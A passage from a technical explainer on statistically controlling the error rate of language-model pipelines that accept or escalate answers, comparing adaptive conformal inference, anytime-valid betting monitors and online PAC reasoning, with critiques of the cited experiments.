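No score is above 1, so once the threshold passes 1, the pipeline accepts nothing and the threshold starts to fall. The threshold can never exceed 1.0095. If it started at 0.90, the last term is at most 11/T, so after 1,000 emails the accepted-error rate is at most 6.1%. This bound doesn't rely on probability, so it holds however the emails, the prompt or the model change.

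But the guarantee covers only a long-run average over all queries. If a quiet period has brought the threshold down to 0.50, the pipeline could accept up to 53 wrong answers in a row before it stops. The rule also requires a quick verdict on every accepted email. Departments could provide this by sending back misdirected emails, but every error they fail to report counts as a right answer.

ACI does not control selective risk either. Suppose that after a shift, 70% of accepted answers are wrong at every threshold, and α is 10%. ACI will settle at about 14% coverage, because 70% of 14% is roughly 10%, but 70% of the accepted answers will still be wrong. No step size can fix this, since the only way to get selective risk down to 10% is to accept nothing.

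### Kotte's shift experiments

Kotte compared ACI with fixed thresholds under three kinds of shift, the mildest of which was drift over time. To test this, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest, keeping the data in its original order, which for news articles is order of publication. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, and ACI missed it in one.

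In the second experiment, Kotte made the test data gradually harder by repeating high-risk cases up to three times as often. The share of fixed thresholds that missed the target rose from 8% to 56%, while the share for ACI stayed below 12%.

The third experiment moved each threshold to a new dataset: from news to social media or Wikipedia for extracting names, and from TriviaQA to NQ Open for answering questions. The target was 10%. Fixed thresholds missed it in 14 of 16 runs, and so did ACI, at all seven step sizes tried. The few runs that met it accepted almost nothing. The results for NQ Open were:

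| Model | Base error rate | Selective risk, fixed threshold | Selective risk, ACI | Coverage, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 56% | 77% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 52% | 79% | 83% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 39% | 34% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 92% |

Kotte's explanation is that the target was out of reach. Base error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required abstaining on at least a third of inputs.

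That can't be the whole explanation, because ACI should at least have kept accepted errors near 10% of all queries. With NQ Open's 3,610 questions and γ = 0.01, the formula above gives an upper bound of 13%, but Qwen2.5-14B's accepted errors were about 67% of all questions.

In the 16 runs, coverage was at least 90% in eight and below 10% in four, probably because the threshold update has a reversed sign. Kotte accepts outputs that score at or above the threshold, but the printed update adds γ(α − errₜ), so an error lowers the threshold and the pipeline accepts more. A series of correct answers raises the threshold until the pipeline accepts nothing. Under this rule, the threshold drifts until the pipeline accepts either almost everything or almost nothing.

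If all the experiments used the printed formula, ACI may have reached 4% under drift over time only because the pipeline accepted very little. Kotte doesn't report coverage for those runs. The drift and gradual-difficulty figures also come from what Kotte calls the original run, and an early version of the program searched for thresholds without the fixed testing order, which may have inflated the failures of fixed thresholds. The 60% and 4% are therefore weak evidence for ACI. With the right sign, ACI would have accepted far less on the new datasets but still missed the selective-risk target, for the reason given above.

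### Releasing outputs only after enough evidence

A more cautious approach is to accept nothing at first, then accept more as evidence of low risk accumulates. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this by adapting the betting test for a fixed calibration set to live use. The method keeps a separate betting account for each of 15 preset thresholds. Whenever a case clears a threshold, a right answer adds money to that threshold's account and a wrong one removes it. The pipeline uses the most permissive threshold whose account currently holds enough money. If none does, it releases nothing.

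If a threshold's risk never falls below the target, its account has at most a 1 in 150 chance of ever reaching 150 units. With 15 thresholds, requiring 150 units would keep the total chance of a false approval to at most 10%. Khosravi and Huo's formula requires 247 units because they reserve part of that 10% (δ) for later restarts. The test is **anytime-valid**, so the operator can check the accounts after every case without weakening the guarantee.

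The drawback is a slow start. With a 10% target and the method's rule for setting stakes, a threshold that every case clears needs about 450 consecutive correct answers before the first release, compared with 22 for the exact binomial test.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 160 streams in 16 settings, which they built by reordering medical and maths questions by score. The method's error rate among released answers never exceeded the target, while ACI's did in 135 streams. But the method released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings, although they say in the abstract that it avoids this in every setting.

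They also tested it on models that kept changing. In five settings, they fine-tuned the model after every 100 questions on answers that had passed an automatic check. The method stayed within its target in all 100 runs and released at least half of the answers, but the targets were loose, at 15% to 40%. In the four settings where they report a comparison, a constant threshold from learn-then-test also stayed within its target, though it released as little as 14% of the answers. This comes close to testing a certified threshold across model updates, but the researchers lengthened each stream fivefold by repeating the same outputs in shuffled order. That mixes outputs from different model versions and lets the monitor count the same evidence several times.

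The guarantee also assumes that the risk changes steadily with the threshold and that drift is limited, so it doesn't cover arbitrary changes. It relies on an automatic checker that gives a verdict on every output, released or not. If the checker can run before release, the operator can hold back everything that fails, so the method is only useful when verdicts arrive after the release decision.

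Kotte describes a monitor that needs no assumption about drift. For each threshold, it computes an upper limit on the average risk of all past cases that cleared it, and it releases outputs only where that limit is within the target. On the 16 transfers to new datasets, it released essentially nothing, so it never missed the target. On a stream of JSON extraction tasks with a 10% target, it released 388 of 600 outputs, none with errors. It withheld the other 212 because Kotte's formula, with a single threshold and δ = 0.10, requires that many error-free cases before the first release.

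A limit on the average error rate so far can stay low even after recent errors rise sharply. Suppose 1,000 emails have cleared the threshold without an error, and then a bad update makes every answer wrong. By the same formula, the pipeline would release 61 wrong answers before the limit passed 10% and releases stopped.

### Why escalated cases need checking too

Kotte also states an impossibility result. If the operator learns only whether accepted outputs were right, and the data can change in any way, no procedure that ever accepts an output can guarantee that the observed error rate among accepted outputs stays within the target at all times.

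In the proof, an adversary makes the first accepted answer wrong, so the error rate after one acceptance is 100%. The procedure cannot prevent this, because whether an answer is right is revealed only after the procedure accepts it.

The obstacle is the requirement that the observed rate stay within the target from the first output. Kotte attributes the result to the missing labels for escalated cases, but the proof doesn't use that restriction. An operator who knew the right answer to every escalated email would still accept the same wrong answer. Kotte's monitor has all the labels, but it avoids the result only because it bounds a different quantity, the average risk of past cases above each threshold.

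If the company can tolerate a fixed number of extra errors, the obstacle disappears, even if it checks only accepted emails. Suppose it applies ACI's update to accepted emails alone, with α = 10%, γ = 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0.90. By the same addition as before, any N accepted emails contain at most 0.10 × N + 11 errors, whatever changes. (This is a derivation, not a published result.)

This rule can get stuck, however. Once the threshold passes 1, the pipeline accepts nothing, so no more verdicts arrive and the threshold stops changing. The pipeline would continue to accept nothing even if the next model update fixed the problem.

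The company can use labels on escalated emails to check whether a stricter threshold is still necessary. Emails that reach the clerk already have labels, but those answered by the large model do not. The company could have the clerk label a random 5% of the emails the small model escalates, which at the current threshold is 14 labels for every 500 emails. The sample has to be random, because labelling only the emails that customers complain about would make the model look worse than it is.

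The simplest option is to check accepted emails at the same 5% rate. The checked emails are then a random sample of current traffic, and the company can use them as a fresh calibration set for learn-then-test. Collecting 500 labels this way takes 10,000 emails. The new threshold has a guarantee only if the source did not change during collection.

### Setting the threshold online

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, which Yu and colleagues released in January 2026, has the opposite gap in its labels. Like *PAC Reasoning*, it measures the loss of a fast model relative to a slow one. The program can observe this loss on escalated questions, where both models answer, but not on accepted ones. It therefore re-checks a random share of the accepted answers:

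1. If the fast answer's uncertainty score is at or above the current threshold, the question goes to the slow model.
2. Otherwise the program normally accepts the fast answer. With a small probability ρ, it runs the slow model anyway and uses that answer.
3. Whenever both models have answered, the program records the loss. If ρ is 5%, a loss found in a re-check counts 20 times as much as one found on an escalated question, to make up for the accepted answers that nobody checked.
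4. Each candidate threshold has a betting account that grows while its weighted losses stay low. The program uses the most permissive threshold for which that account and those of all stricter thresholds hold at least 1/δ units.

At first every question goes to the slow model, so the method needs no separate calibration set. The re-check rate ρ determines how long this phase lasts. When re-checks are rare, each one carries a heavy weight, so the stakes have to be small enough that one bad result doesn't empty an account. With a tolerance of 8% and δ = 0.10, an account needs about 550 questions without a loss to reach 10 units if ρ is 5%, but only about 60 if ρ starts at 50%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a high rate and lowering it later.

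If all questions come from one unchanging source, the expected loss per question stays within the tolerance at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ. Yu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for streams that change. They split δ among the thresholds and bound a weighted average of the losses that the current threshold would have caused on past questions, so the next question could still be much riskier. Their experiments on changing streams used the more permissive rule for unchanging sources, so the weaker guarantee doesn't cover them.

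The experiments used two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each and δ = 0.10. In one experiment, the fixed threshold of *PAC Reasoning* was calibrated on hard questions, but later questions were easier, so it saved almost nothing. The online method sent only 19% of questions to the slow model and used 59% of the tokens the slow model alone would have used, while the average loss stayed within the 8% tolerance. In another, the questions became harder over time, and the loss exceeded the 5% tolerance with the fixed threshold but not with the online method.

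The loss is relative to the slow model, so the method cannot detect an update that makes both models wrong in the same way. The company could avoid this by replacing the slow model with the clerk, so that the loss measures real errors. The clerk would then read the 280 of every 500 emails that the small model escalates and, if ρ is 5%, about 11 of the 220 it accepts.
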